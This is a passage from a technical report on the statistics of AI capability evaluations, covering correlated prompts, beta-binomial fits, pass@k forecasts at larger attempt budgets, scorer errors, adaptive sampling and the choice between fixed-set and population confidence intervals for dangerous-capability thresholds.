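The typical sign of dependence between tasks is that similar tasks have similar success counts. Two randomly chosen tasks in the running data differ by 3.6 successes on average (own arithmetic). If pairs with similar wording differ by much less, the evaluator should group those tasks or give them a shared effect in the model.

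*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouping prompts whose embeddings are close. The number of groups is unknown and has its own prior. All prompts in a group share one success probability, and the overall score weights every group equally.

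A test of the method used four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a security scanner for language models. Each set had 36 to 64 prompts, and two small models answered each prompt 25 times. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Grouping the prompts reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73% and also improved the log predictive score on held-out prompts. The results were close to those from human-made groups.

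The method solves only part of the problem because it leaves out the uncertainty about which groups the benchmark happens to contain. For one attack set, grouping narrowed the usual 95% interval for the success rate from 22–40% to 24–28%, although having fewer independent prompts should make conclusions about a wider class of attacks less certain. The narrower interval describes only the average over the groups in the benchmark. Each group also has its own fixed uniform prior, so the method does not pool information between groups as the beta-binomial does between tasks.

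### Two groups instead of one continuum

A suite may mix tasks of ordinary difficulty with tasks the system cannot solve at all, perhaps because it lacks a tool. One sign would be many tasks with no successes and a cluster of tasks with moderate success rates, separated by a gap. This pattern is hard to recognise with 12 tasks.

For example, suppose that 36% of tasks are impossible and the rest have success probabilities spread uniformly between 0 and 1. This mixture predicts 5.0 tasks with no successes, 0.7 with ten successes and a count variance of 12.2. It passes all three checks, and the data in the running example are still about a third as likely under it as under Beta(0.25, 0.75) (own arithmetic).

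Evaluators can use transcripts to check whether the system made a real attempt at each failed task or stopped at the same obstacle every time, which the counts cannot show. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) separates the share of runs that fail to clear an initial hurdle from the variation among the rest. It reports the intraclass correlation both with and without the failed runs, because selecting runs by their outcome can bias the estimate.

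A few identical results don't show that a task is impossible. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) interprets one model's three equally low scores on an office task as a sign of deterministic failure. Another model scored 0.80 on the same task in one run and 0.10 in another. If attempts are scored as pass or fail, a system with a 30% success rate fails three times in a row 34% of the time (own arithmetic).

### Errors by the automatic scorer

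An automatic scorer's errors can look like rare successes. If the scorer wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, a system that cannot solve any task still has a 70% chance of at least one recorded success in 120 attempts, and its apparent pass@100 on a single task would be 63% (own arithmetic).

A posterior predictive check will not reveal scorer errors that occur at a constant rate, because they look exactly like a small success probability and the model fits them as one. False successes tend to appear singly and on many tasks, as do real successes when the system has a small chance at every task.

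When a task has very few successes, someone should therefore read the transcript of each one. In the running data, this means reading four transcripts from the three tasks with one or two successes. If both single successes were false, the number of tasks without a success would rise from five to seven. Llewellyn and colleagues reviewed the scoring rules before choosing their attack sets, because some of Garak's scorers only search a response for particular strings.

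Wrongly rejected successes have the opposite effect. If a scorer rejects 5% of correct solutions, a task that the model always solves will show ten successes in ten attempts only 60% of the time (own arithmetic). If the scorer rejects every correct solution to a task, that task looks impossible. Transcripts of failures are therefore worth sampling too, especially for tasks the evaluator expected to be easy.

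### What ten attempts cannot confirm

A good fit to ten attempts per task does not show that the fitted distribution of success probabilities is accurate near zero. A task with a 0.1% success probability has no successes in ten attempts 99% of the time, and an impossible task never has any, so their counts are almost always the same.

Larger evaluations reduce the problem slowly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes 52 identical runs per pairing on a single coding task, far more than most evaluations have the budget for. Even so, a task with a 1% success probability would have no successes in 52 attempts 59% of the time. The beta fit and the mixture with 36% impossible tasks both pass the checks on the running example's data, but they give a pass@100 of 74% and 63%, respectively (own arithmetic).

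## Predicting success at larger attempt budgets

An evaluator who has run ten attempts per task may need to know what 100 or 1,000 attempts would achieve, since users can keep trying after the evaluation ends. The beta-binomial can forecast success at any budget. As the budget grows past ten attempts, the forecast depends less on the observed success counts and more on the assumed shape of the distribution of success rates near zero.

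### Pass@k under a beta distribution

A task with success probability θ remains unsolved after k attempts with probability (1 − θ)ᵏ. Multiplying the beta density by this factor adds k to the exponent of 1 − θ, so the integral over θ is again a beta function:

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

The formula also follows from considering one attempt at a time. After j failures at a new task, the distribution of its success probability is Beta(α, β + j), so the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(κ + j). Under Beta(0.25, 0.75), the first attempt has a 25% chance of success. The tenth has a 2.5% chance if the first nine failed, and the hundredth has a 0.25% chance if the first 99 failed. Multiplying the failure probabilities of successive attempts gives the share of tasks that remain unsolved.

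On the running fit, pass@10 is 55%, compared with 94% under one shared success rate. Pass@100 is 74% and pass@1,000 is 85% (own arithmetic).

For large k, the ratio of gamma functions inside the formula simplifies to a power of k:

unsolved share ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · k^(−α)

For the running fit, this approximation is 0.82 · k^(−0.25), which is within half a percentage point of the exact value even at k = 10. Increasing the budget tenfold reduces the unsolved share to 56% of its previous value. Halving the share takes 16 times as many attempts (own arithmetic).

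These figures apply to a new task from the population. To forecast 100 more attempts at each of the 12 tested tasks, the evaluator uses each task's own posterior to compute the chance of at least one success, then averages these chances. The average is 76% for 100 more attempts and 87% for 1,000 (own arithmetic). Nearly all of the predicted failures are on the five tasks with no success so far.

### Where direct estimation stops

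The unbiased estimator from Chen and colleagues makes no assumption about how success probabilities vary, but it needs at least k recorded attempts per task. Every unbiased estimator has this limit, because the expected value of any statistic computed from the successes in n attempts is a polynomial in θ of degree at most n, and (1 − θ)ᵏ has degree k.

The estimator also becomes noisier as k approaches n. At k = n, the estimate for a task is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* derives the variance for a single task as θ(1 − θ)/n at k = 1 and (1 − θ)ⁿ − (1 − θ)²ⁿ at k = n. For a task with a 5% success probability and ten attempts, the standard deviation rises from 7 percentage points at k = 1 to 49 points at k = 10 (own arithmetic).

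Putting each task's raw success rate into 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ would still give the five tasks without a success an estimated probability of zero at every budget, so the forecast could never exceed 7/12, or 58%.

### Exponential curves that average to a power law

Earlier work on repeated sampling found that −log(pass@k), where pass@k is the average success rate across a benchmark with k attempts per task, often falls as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that this is puzzling because, on any single task, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. A task with a 10% success probability per attempt remains unsolved 35% of the time after ten attempts, but only 0.003% after 100 (own arithmetic).

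The study tested models from Pythia, a family of open language models, on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Each problem's curve fell exponentially, as the calculation predicts, while the average over the problems followed a power law.

The share of tasks still unsolved after many attempts depends mainly on the left tail of the distribution, the tasks with success probabilities close to zero. After k attempts, the system has probably solved most tasks with a success probability well above 1/k and few of those well below it, so the unsolved share tracks the share of tasks below roughly 1/k. Under Beta(0.25, 0.75), 28% of tasks have a success probability below 1%, and 26% remain unsolved after 100 attempts. Similarly, 16% have a success probability below 0.1%, and 15% remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts (own arithmetic).

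Schaeffer and colleagues state this as a theorem. If the density of θ near zero behaves like Cθ^(b−1), with C and b positive, then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

When pass@k is close to 1, −log(pass@k) nearly equals the unsolved share. The main step replaces (1 − θ)ᵏ with e^(−kθ), which is accurate for small θ. The integral of e^(−kθ) · Cθ^(b−1) over θ is then CΓ(b)k^(−b). The converse also holds under mild conditions, so if the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must have the form Cθ^(b−1).

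For a beta distribution, b equals α and C equals 1/B(α, β), which reproduces the large-k formula above. The exponent depends on α alone, while β affects only the constant in front. Other shapes near zero lead to different curves:

| Distribution of θ near zero | Unsolved share at large k |
|---|---|
| Density proportional to θ^(b−1) | Falls as k^(−b) |
| No task below some positive minimum θ₀ | Falls at least as fast as (1 − θ₀)ᵏ |
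| A share w of tasks is impossible | Levels off at w |

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that so many benchmarks have a power-law tail because designers deliberately include a spread of difficulties and because researchers pay more attention to results that show a neat pattern. Neither reason guarantees a power law for a dangerous-capability suite.

The theorem also suggests estimating the exponent by fitting a distribution to the tasks' success rates and reading the exponent from its left tail, instead of fitting a line to pass@k at several budgets. Tasks with no successes in n attempts go into a bin between zero and 1/n, because n attempts cannot determine their success rates more precisely. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method had about one tenth of the relative error of the line fit, which Schaeffer and colleagues equate to using 100 to 10,000 times less computation.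 On the real mathematics data, the two methods agreed when both used all the attempts.

The tenfold gain applies to the exponent α, not to pass@k itself, and comes from data the researchers generated. Small errors in α still matter at large budgets. If the constant stays the same, an error of 0.05 changes the unsolved share after 1,000 attempts by a factor of 1.4 (own arithmetic).

### Fitting a line or fitting the counts

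Kazdan and Schaeffer later worked together on *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, which criticises both the line fit and the binned method from the earlier paper. The line fit that it examines regresses the logarithm of pass@k on the logarithm of k and extends the line to larger budgets. The paper gives four objections:

- The estimates at different k come from the same attempts, so they are not independent.
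- Their variances differ, while ordinary least squares assumes equal variances.
- Pass@k may not follow a power law on every dataset.
- Where a power law does hold, it applies only at large k, and a small evaluation may show mostly the part of the curve that comes before it.

A regression over small budgets makes the remaining tasks look easier than they are. In the running data, a line through the unbiased estimates for k = 1 to 10 reaches 100% at about 41 attempts and gives a pass@100 of 138%. Using log(−log(pass@k)) instead keeps the forecast below 100%, but gives 81% at 100 attempts and an exponent of 0.41. Even if Beta(0.25, 0.75) were exactly right, the slope between one and ten attempts would be 0.36 instead of 0.25 (own arithmetic).

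The binned method errs in the opposite direction because it sorts tasks by their observed success rates and treats those rates as the true probabilities. A task with a 10% success probability has no successes in ten attempts 35% of the time, and the method then places it in the lowest bin. The paper demonstrates the bias by simulating 100 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, with success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The binned fit gave too much weight to probabilities near 0, and so underestimated success at large budgets.

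The beta-binomial likelihood introduced earlier fixes this problem because it accounts for chance variation in each count and needs no bins. In another simulation with uniform success probabilities, the researchers made four attempts at each of 64 problems, 256 in total, and forecast pass@1,000. The root-mean-square error was 17 percentage points for the binned method and 0.4 points for the beta-binomial (calculated here from the reported squared errors). The test favours the beta-binomial because a uniform distribution is itself a beta distribution with α = β = 1 and leaves almost no tasks unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

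A harder test uses real records of 10,000 attempts per problem on MATH and Code Contests, a collection of competitive programming tasks. The researchers fitted each method to a small part of the records and compared its forecasts with the success rates in the full records. The beta-binomial forecasts came closest on both benchmarks. On MATH, they had the lowest mean squared error at nearly every combination of sampling budget and k. The line fits often produced success rates above 100%, and the binned forecasts were consistently too low at large k.

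This comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the likelihood. The beta-binomial used attempts that the researchers had concentrated on hard problems, while the other methods used the same number of attempts for every problem. The paper acknowledges that the benefit of the sampling strategy is difficult to isolate on its real datasets.

It also notes that unlimited data would not remove errors caused by the beta assumption. As attempts at a fixed set of problems accumulate, the fit converges to the beta distribution that best matches their success probabilities. The pass@k predicted from that distribution can still differ from the true value if no beta distribution describes those problems well.

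### A disagreement about the scaled beta

The two papers differ on whether the distribution needs a third parameter. An ordinary beta distribution covers success probabilities from 0 to 1, whereas a scaled version adds a scale parameter, the maximum success probability, which the analyst estimates. Schaeffer and colleagues found this parameter critical for a good fit because the highest success rate on many of their datasets was only about 1% or 10%. They reported this for the Kumaraswamy distribution, which resembles the beta and has the same power-law tail.

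*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* found that the scale parameter did not improve predictions, even with a likelihood derived for the scaled distribution that avoids the earlier estimate of the maximum success probability. The paper objects to that estimate, which multiplies the highest observed success rate by (n + 1)/n. In the running data, one task has ten successes in ten attempts, so the formula would put the maximum at 110% (own arithmetic).

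Both findings can be true because the maximum matters for describing the whole distribution, especially when no task has a high success rate, while forecasts at large k depend mainly on the left tail. An ordinary beta with a large β can also keep nearly all success probabilities low. The running data include a task that the system always solved, so there is no reason to add a maximum below 1 for them.

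### Spending more attempts on the hardest tasks

Further attempts at a task with eight successes in ten would hardly change a forecast for 100 attempts. The sampling strategy in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* therefore favours hard tasks:

1. Find the tasks with the fewest successes so far.
2. Among these, keep the ones with the fewest attempts.
3. Choose one of them at random and run one attempt.
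4. Repeat until the sampling budget runs out, then fit the beta-binomial to all the counts.

In the running example, the next attempts would go in turn to the five tasks the system has not yet solved. Once the system solves one of them, that task gets no more attempts until the system has also solved the other four.

The paper supports this strategy with a calculation for a simpler estimator, which puts each task's observed rate into 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ. If the success probabilities were known, the variance would be smallest with attempts in proportion to

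√[θ(1 − θ)^(2k−1)]

This expression is largest at θ = 1/(2k), or 0.5% for a budget of 100. A task with that success probability should get about 30 times as many attempts as one at 5% (own arithmetic). The calculation does not cover the beta-binomial forecast, but the researchers conjecture that a similar strategy also reduces that forecast's variance.

Choosing tasks by their earlier results does not bias the likelihood, because the choice depends only on outcomes already in the data, but it can bias raw success rates. If an evaluator keeps trying a task until its first success and then divides one by the number of attempts, the estimate for a task with a 10% success probability averages 26% (own arithmetic). The evaluator should therefore fit the model to the counts instead of averaging the raw rates.

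In the paper's simulations, the strategy helped most when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones. It helped little or not at all when most problems were hard, because equal allocation already spends most attempts on hard problems in that case. Many dangerous-capability suites consist mostly of hard problems.

The adaptive strategy can also keep attempting an impossible task indefinitely, which is sometimes useful. In one simulation, each attempt had a 30% chance of success on half of the problems and no chance on the other half. Equal allocation overestimated pass@1,000 because it made too few attempts per problem to distinguish impossible problems from hard ones, while the adaptive strategy converged quickly to the correct value of 50%. An evaluator with a limited budget should still cap the number of attempts per task.

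Adaptive allocation for pass@k differs from stopping rules for an average success rate, such as those in the optstop package. The optstop rules tend to need the most data where success rates are near 50%, because outcomes vary most there.

### How uncertainty about κ affects the forecast

Several values of κ fit the running data almost equally well. The table holds the mean at 25% and varies only the concentration (own arithmetic):

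| κ | α | Log-likelihood | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | −23.9 | 25% | 44% | 58% | 68% |
| 1 | 0.25 | −23.1 | 25% | 55% | 74% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.5 | −24.0 | 25% | 66% | 89% | 96% |

The log-likelihoods differ by less than one, so the data hardly favour one row over another. The three rows' forecasts agree for a single attempt but differ by 22 percentage points at ten attempts and by 31 at 100.

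At 1,000 attempts the gap narrows to 28 points, because pass@k cannot exceed 100%. But the ratio between the unsolved shares keeps growing. The share with κ = 0.5 is 1.7 times as large as with κ = 2 after ten attempts, 3.7 times after 100 and 8.8 times after 1,000 (own arithmetic). The ratio grows because κ changes α, the exponent of the power law.

The evaluator includes this uncertainty by converting each posterior draw of the mean and κ to α and β, then computing pass@k. The middle 95% of the results form an interval for the population's pass@k. This interval can be wide even when the estimate of pass@1 is precise.

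The interval assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, so it leaves out uncertainty about whether they do. Checks on held-out attempts can reveal a poor fit at budgets up to the number already run, but if every task has had ten attempts, they cannot test the forecast for a hundredth.

### Why ten attempts cannot reveal the left tail

Ten attempts per task would not determine pass@100, even if the evaluator could run them on infinitely many tasks. The counts would show only the exact share of tasks with zero successes, one success, and so on up to ten.

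With n attempts per task, the share of tasks with s successes is the average, over the distribution of θ, of

C(n, s) · θˢ · (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ

This is a polynomial in θ of degree n, so its average depends only on the first n moments of the distribution, which are the averages of θ, θ², …, θⁿ. Conversely, the average of C(s, j)/C(n, j) over tasks equals the average of θʲ for every j up to n. The counts therefore determine the first n moments and contain no other information about the distribution.

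Pass@k is one minus the average of (1 − θ)ᵏ, so it depends on the first k moments of the distribution of θ. With n attempts per task, two distributions with the same first n moments give identical probabilities for the success counts, so adding more tasks cannot distinguish them. Their pass@k can still differ when k exceeds n. Any forecast beyond n attempts therefore depends partly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

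If a task's success probability θ follows Beta(0.25, 0.75), the average of θ is 0.25 and the average of θ² is 0.156. Both averages are the same in a population where 60% of tasks are impossible and the other 40% each have a success probability of 62.5%. Both populations therefore have a pass@2 of 34%, and data with two attempts per task cannot distinguish them, however many tasks are included. However, pass@100 is 74% for the beta population and 40% for the other (own arithmetic).

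More attempts per task narrow the range of possible shapes, but slowly. If the true distribution is Beta(0.25, 0.75), standard bounds for distributions with known moments give the largest share of impossible tasks that would produce the same counts (own arithmetic):

| Attempts per task | Largest undetectable share of impossible tasks | Resulting ceiling on pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
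| 10 | 32% | 68% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |

At ten attempts per task, another distribution with the same first ten moments has no task with a success probability below about 0.9%, so its pass@1,000 is almost 100%. Even if the distribution of success counts were known exactly, pass@1,000 could therefore be anything from 68% to almost 100%, while the beta formula gives 85% (own arithmetic).

Real evaluations also have uncertainty from the small number of tasks. If the five unsolved tasks in the running data are impossible, pass@k on the tested set never exceeds 58%. The beta fit instead predicts 87% for 1,000 more attempts at the same tasks, because a beta distribution gives no probability to a success rate of exactly zero and so assumes that every task would eventually be solved.

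Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate an animal population from repeated trapping. Trapping records can't show how many animals almost never enter a trap, so the estimated total depends on what the analyst assumes about them.

An evaluator can show this dependence by also fitting a mixture that includes impossible tasks, as in the previous section. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* tests such a mixture on its mathematics and coding data. If the two distributions fit the counts equally well but give different forecasts, the evaluator should report both. Only more attempts or outside knowledge, such as evidence that the system lacks a necessary tool, can narrow the difference.

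Similarly, the paper's own benchmark data include 10,000 attempts per problem, so they cannot measure success probabilities below about 1 in 10,000. The paper uses dozens to hundreds of samples to forecast success at up to 10,000 attempts, and notes that frontier developers face budgets several orders of magnitude larger. It also suggests that power-law fits may work better for developers who can collect far more samples.

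### A numerical floor changes the forecast

Software settings can also determine the left tail without the evaluator noticing. For example, the 0.25% floor in optstop's log-odds model gives every task at least a 92% chance of success in 1,000 attempts.

If the five unsolved tasks in the running data were impossible, the true pass@1,000 for the tested set could be at most 58%. A forecast with a floor on each task's success probability would be at least 96% if the system solved the other seven tasks (own arithmetic). The floor also changes the shape of the curve by making the unsolved share fall exponentially with more attempts, whereas a power law would leave some tasks unsolved for a very long time.

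Pilditch built the package to estimate the mean success probability, and giving an impossible task a 0.25% chance instead of zero raises that mean by at most 0.25 percentage points.

### More attempts or longer attempts

A larger budget can allow more attempts or longer ones, but pass@k describes only the effect of more attempts. A system that makes eight separate attempts starts over each time, while in one attempt eight times as long it can continue from its earlier work.

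Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, compared these uses of a budget on 57 olympiad problems that require full proofs. They tested Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The total budget was eight blocks of 200,000 output tokens, the units of text that a language model produces. They divided it into eight attempts of one block, two attempts of four blocks, or one attempt of eight blocks. Two of the models also made four attempts of two blocks each.

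Their framework splits a proof into discovery, which means finding a workable strategy, and execution, which means turning that strategy into a complete proof. Let δ be the probability of discovering a strategy in a given block if the system has not yet found one, and let ε(j) be the probability of completing the proof within j blocks of the discovery. The chance of success within K blocks is then

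Σ δ(1 − δ)^(i−1) · ε(K − i + 1), summed over i from 1 to K

Each term covers the case where the model discovers a correct strategy in block i, which leaves K − i + 1 blocks to execute it. To measure ε, the researchers gave the model a correct strategy in at most 25 words and recorded how many blocks it needed to finish the proof.

If one block is always enough for execution, every way of dividing the budget gives the same chance of success. If execution takes longer and discovery is rare, a single long attempt is best. Suppose the chance of completing a proof is 25% after one block, 50% after two, 75% after three and 100% after four. With rare discoveries and a budget of four blocks, one long attempt is about 2.5 times as likely to succeed as four short attempts together (own arithmetic). Short attempts are better if extra time never helps execution but a fresh start might.

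One of the baselines in the study closely resembles the model used here. It fits a beta distribution to the success counts from 24 short attempts per problem and updates that distribution for each problem. It then forecasts a long attempt as if every additional block were another independent short attempt. The table compares its error with that of the discovery-and-execution model, in solved trials out of 171 (root-mean-square error over the course of the attempts):

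| Model | One attempt of eight blocks, beta baseline / discovery and execution | Two attempts of four blocks, beta baseline / discovery and execution |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.31 / 6.25 | 5.58 / 5.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.98 / 3.93 | 2.83 / 2.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.86 / 3.66 | 3.03 / 3.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.20 / 2.87 | 9.10 / 2.96 |

The beta baseline was better for GPT-5.5 and much worse for Claude Opus 4.8. The difference comes from how the models execute a strategy. When the researchers supplied the strategy, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs in the first block and 168 within eight blocks, so longer attempts could add little. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 in the first block and 153 within eight. The baseline treated its extra time as fresh attempts, which ignored the progress the model had already made.

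The large errors came mainly from equating longer attempts with more attempts, so they don't show how well a beta distribution predicts large attempt budgets. The baseline had 24 recorded attempts per problem and forecast a total of only eight blocks, so it did not need to extrapolate into the left tail. An alternative baseline that used the unbiased estimator instead of a beta had almost the same error for Claude Opus 4.8 on the single long attempt (7.16).

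The total length of an attempt can affect the success rate in its first block. When Muse Spark 1.2 made four attempts of two blocks each, it solved 93 of 171 trials, while the discovery-and-execution model predicted 78.5 and the beta baseline had a similarly large error. Its success rate in the first block of these attempts was 34.8%, compared with 27.0% in attempts of only one block. Hasan and colleagues suggest that this could be because the prompt stated the total budget, but they did not test that explanation. Evaluators should therefore report the length of each attempt alongside k, and measure success again if the length changes.

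## Separating the three sources of uncertainty in a dangerous-capability estimate

The fitted model gives a 25% chance of success in one attempt at a new task. Any single attempt can succeed or fail by luck, the new task may be easier or harder than average, and 12 tasks give only a rough estimate of what the average is. The law of total variance separates these three contributions. With Y = 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

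Var(Y) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + E[Var(θ | μ, κ)] + Var(μ)

The terms on the right are within-task noise, between-task spread and uncertainty about the mean.

The last term is the easiest to calculate. With m tasks and n attempts at each, the estimated mean has variance μ(1 − μ)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/(mn) under the beta-binomial model, which is 0.1875 × 5.5/120, or about 0.009, for the running data. The other two terms make up the rest of the total variance in the proportions 1 − ρ and ρ, which are equal here because ρ = 0.5 (own arithmetic).

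| Source | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Within-task noise | 0.089 | 47.7% |
| Between-task spread | 0.089 | 47.7% |
| Uncertainty about the mean | 0.009 | 4.6% |
| Total | 0.1875 | 100% |

The split is uncertain because κ is uncertain. Across the likelihood interval from the fitting section, ρ ranges from 0.26 to 0.77 and the between-task term from 0.047 to 0.135 (own arithmetic). The total variance stays at 0.1875, because an outcome that is 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise always has a variance of 0.25 × 0.75. Predicting a single attempt at a single random task therefore requires only the 25% success rate.

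### Repeated attempts

The split matters once there is more than one attempt. The probability of at least one success is 0.55 for ten attempts at one randomly chosen task and 0.94 for one attempt at each of ten different tasks. The single-task probability is lower because all ten attempts may be at an impossible task, whereas switching tasks draws a new difficulty for each attempt.

Both figures use the fitted parameter values. Averaging over the uncertainty about the mean lowers them to about 0.53 and 0.90 (own calculation, with κ fixed at 1). That uncertainty was a small part of the total uncertainty for a single attempt, but all ten attempts share the same unknown mean, so a new task does not give the system a new chance at a higher one.

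Let W, B and P be the three variances in the order of the table. The share of successes in N attempts then has the variance

- W/N + B + P if all N attempts are at one new task
- (W + B)/N + P if each attempt is at a different new task

With ten attempts, the standard deviation of the observed success rate is 33 percentage points if all the attempts are at one task and 16 if each is at a different task. With 1,000 attempts, the corresponding figures are 31 and 9 points (own arithmetic). Repeating one task averages out luck, and using different tasks also averages out the differences between them, but neither removes the evaluator's uncertainty about the mean success rate across tasks.

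### Two averages and their intervals

An evaluator who reports "25%" with an interval has to decide which average the interval is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, which corresponds to the fixed task set. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to them, which corresponds to the task population.

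For the fixed set, the only uncertainty is luck in the attempts, and the standard error is √[μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/(mn)], or 2.8 points. For the population, the choice of tasks adds uncertainty and raises the standard error to 9.3 points. The usual binomial formula, √[p̂(1 − p̂)/120], gives 4.0 points. This is too large for the fixed set because it includes the differences between tasks, and too small for the population because it treats each of the 120 attempts as if it were at a separate task.

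| 95% interval | Chance of covering the fixed-set average | Chance of covering the population average |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set: 25% ± 5.5 points | 95% | 45% |
| Binomial formula: 25% ± 7.7 points | 99% | 60% |
| Population: 25% ± 18 points | practically 100% | 95% |

The coverage figures are this report's own calculations and assume normal distributions and a known ρ. In practice, the evaluator must also estimate the spread from the 12 tasks. If the evaluator uses the standard deviation of the 12 observed success rates and a t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom, the population interval widens to about ±22 points.

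The choice of average can decide whether a system counts as dangerous. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a danger threshold of 25% correct answers and point out that a bare score is little help near the threshold, because few people would call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. They therefore argue for basing decisions on probabilities. For the running data and a threshold of 20%, the probability of exceeding the threshold is 96% for the tested tasks and 71% for the population (own arithmetic, treating the normal intervals as posterior distributions). A rule that requires 90% confidence before safeguards apply would trigger them based on the average for the tested tasks but not the average for the population.

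The NIST report applies the distinction to 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, the intervals on GPQA-Diamond's science questions were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The summary also assesses a common shortcut, which divides the standard deviation of the question results by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The shortcut agrees with the binomial formula when each question has one attempt, so an evaluator who had made one attempt at each of 120 tasks could use ±7.7 points for the population. The formula fails in the running example because there are only 12 tasks.

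Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, a family that includes the log-odds model from the fitting section. In their tests, these models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than methods without a regression, but required more assumptions about the data. The models also separate variance between questions from variance within them. NIST reports that the tested models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about simple tables and one with logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. The table questions differed more from one another than the logic questions did, and results for a given table question were more consistent. Extra attempts would therefore increase the share of questions solved by a smaller amount on the table set than on the logic set.

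### Why a 94% interval covered the truth 80% of the time

Even specialists can easily confuse the two averages, as seems to have happened in the optstop package. In the simulation comparing the log-odds model with the beta-binomial, the nominal 94% intervals contained the true population mean only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the shortfall to finite samples, moderate differences between items and the indirect way the model estimates the population mean.

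The package's definition of its target points to a more specific explanation. The paper calls the target the population-level success probability, but the formula in its appendix is

Θ = (1/N) Σ θᵢ

where the sum runs over the N items in the evaluation. This is the average for the fixed set. The simulation then checked whether the interval contained μ, the average of the distribution from which it had drawn the items.

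The expected coverage follows from the two standard errors. The fixed-set variance divided by the population variance is

(1 − ρ)/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] = κ/(κ + n)

The simulation used κ = 10 and ten attempts per item, so the ratio is one half and the fixed-set standard error is 0.71 times the population standard error. A 94% interval extends 1.88 standard errors on each side. If those are fixed-set standard errors, the interval extends only 1.33 population standard errors and covers μ about 82% of the time (own arithmetic). Coverage in the simulation was 80% for the log-odds model and 81% for the beta-binomial, with 375 data sets per model. Both differences from 82% are within simulation error.

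The interval widths provide an independent check. Averaged over the simulated conditions with true means from 10% to 90%, intervals should be 0.071 wide for the fixed set and 0.100 wide for the population. Pilditch reports 0.070 for both models. At true means of 5% and 95%, the predicted width for the fixed set is 0.038, and the reported widths are 0.039 and 0.038 (predicted widths are own calculations). This explanation rests on the paper's formula and the match between the predicted and reported widths. Running the simulation code with the other target would confirm it.

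In another test in the same paper, Pilditch replayed nine completed evaluations in 15 random orders each, stopped them early, and checked whether the intervals contained the estimate from the full run. All 90 intervals did for the six evaluations with pass-or-fail or continuous scores, but only 13 of 45 did for the three with ordered ratings. Pilditch attributes this low coverage to a mismatch in targets, because the interval is for the most common rating but the reference value was the mean. The reference value always came from the same set of items, so the test did not measure whether the intervals allowed for a different set. The stopped data were also part of the full run, which makes agreement more likely.

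The mismatch grows with the spread between tasks and with the number of attempts. With κ = 1, a 95% interval for the fixed set covers the population mean 45% of the time with ten attempts, as in the table above, and 15% with 100 attempts (own arithmetic). The extra attempts narrow the interval around the tested tasks' average but don't bring that average closer to the population mean. To estimate the population mean from a log-odds model, an evaluator should average the success probability in each posterior draw over many newly simulated tasks instead of the tested ones.

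### More tasks or more attempts

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, derive the variance of a benchmark score without assuming any particular distribution of difficulty. In the notation used here, with σ² for the variance of the tasks' success probabilities, it is

(μ − μ² − σ²)/(mn) + σ²/m

More attempts per task reduce only the first term, and more tasks reduce both. For the running data, the formula gives the following standard errors (own arithmetic):

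| Design | Total attempts | Standard error, fixed set | Standard error, population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks × 10 attempts | 120 | 0.028 | 0.093 |
| 12 tasks × 20 attempts | 240 | 0.020 | 0.091 |
| 24 tasks × 10 attempts | 240 | 0.020 | 0.066 |
| 24 tasks × 5 attempts | 120 | 0.028 | 0.068 |
| 12 tasks × unlimited attempts | unlimited | 0 | 0.088 |

Doubling the attempts at the same tasks adds 120 attempts and lowers the population standard error from 0.093 to 0.091. Using those 120 attempts to double the number of tasks instead lowers it to 0.066. Spreading the original 120 attempts over 24 tasks would lower it almost as much.

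Sampling more answers per question also has diminishing returns on real benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from four open models. On MuSR, a 756-question reasoning benchmark, the standard error for Ministral 8B was 1.82 points with one answer per question and 0.91 with 50. Four times as many questions, with one answer each, would also have halved it (my calculation). On GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, 50 answers per question reduced the standard error for Llama 3.1 70B only from 0.56 to 0.45, because the model consistently answered most questions correctly.

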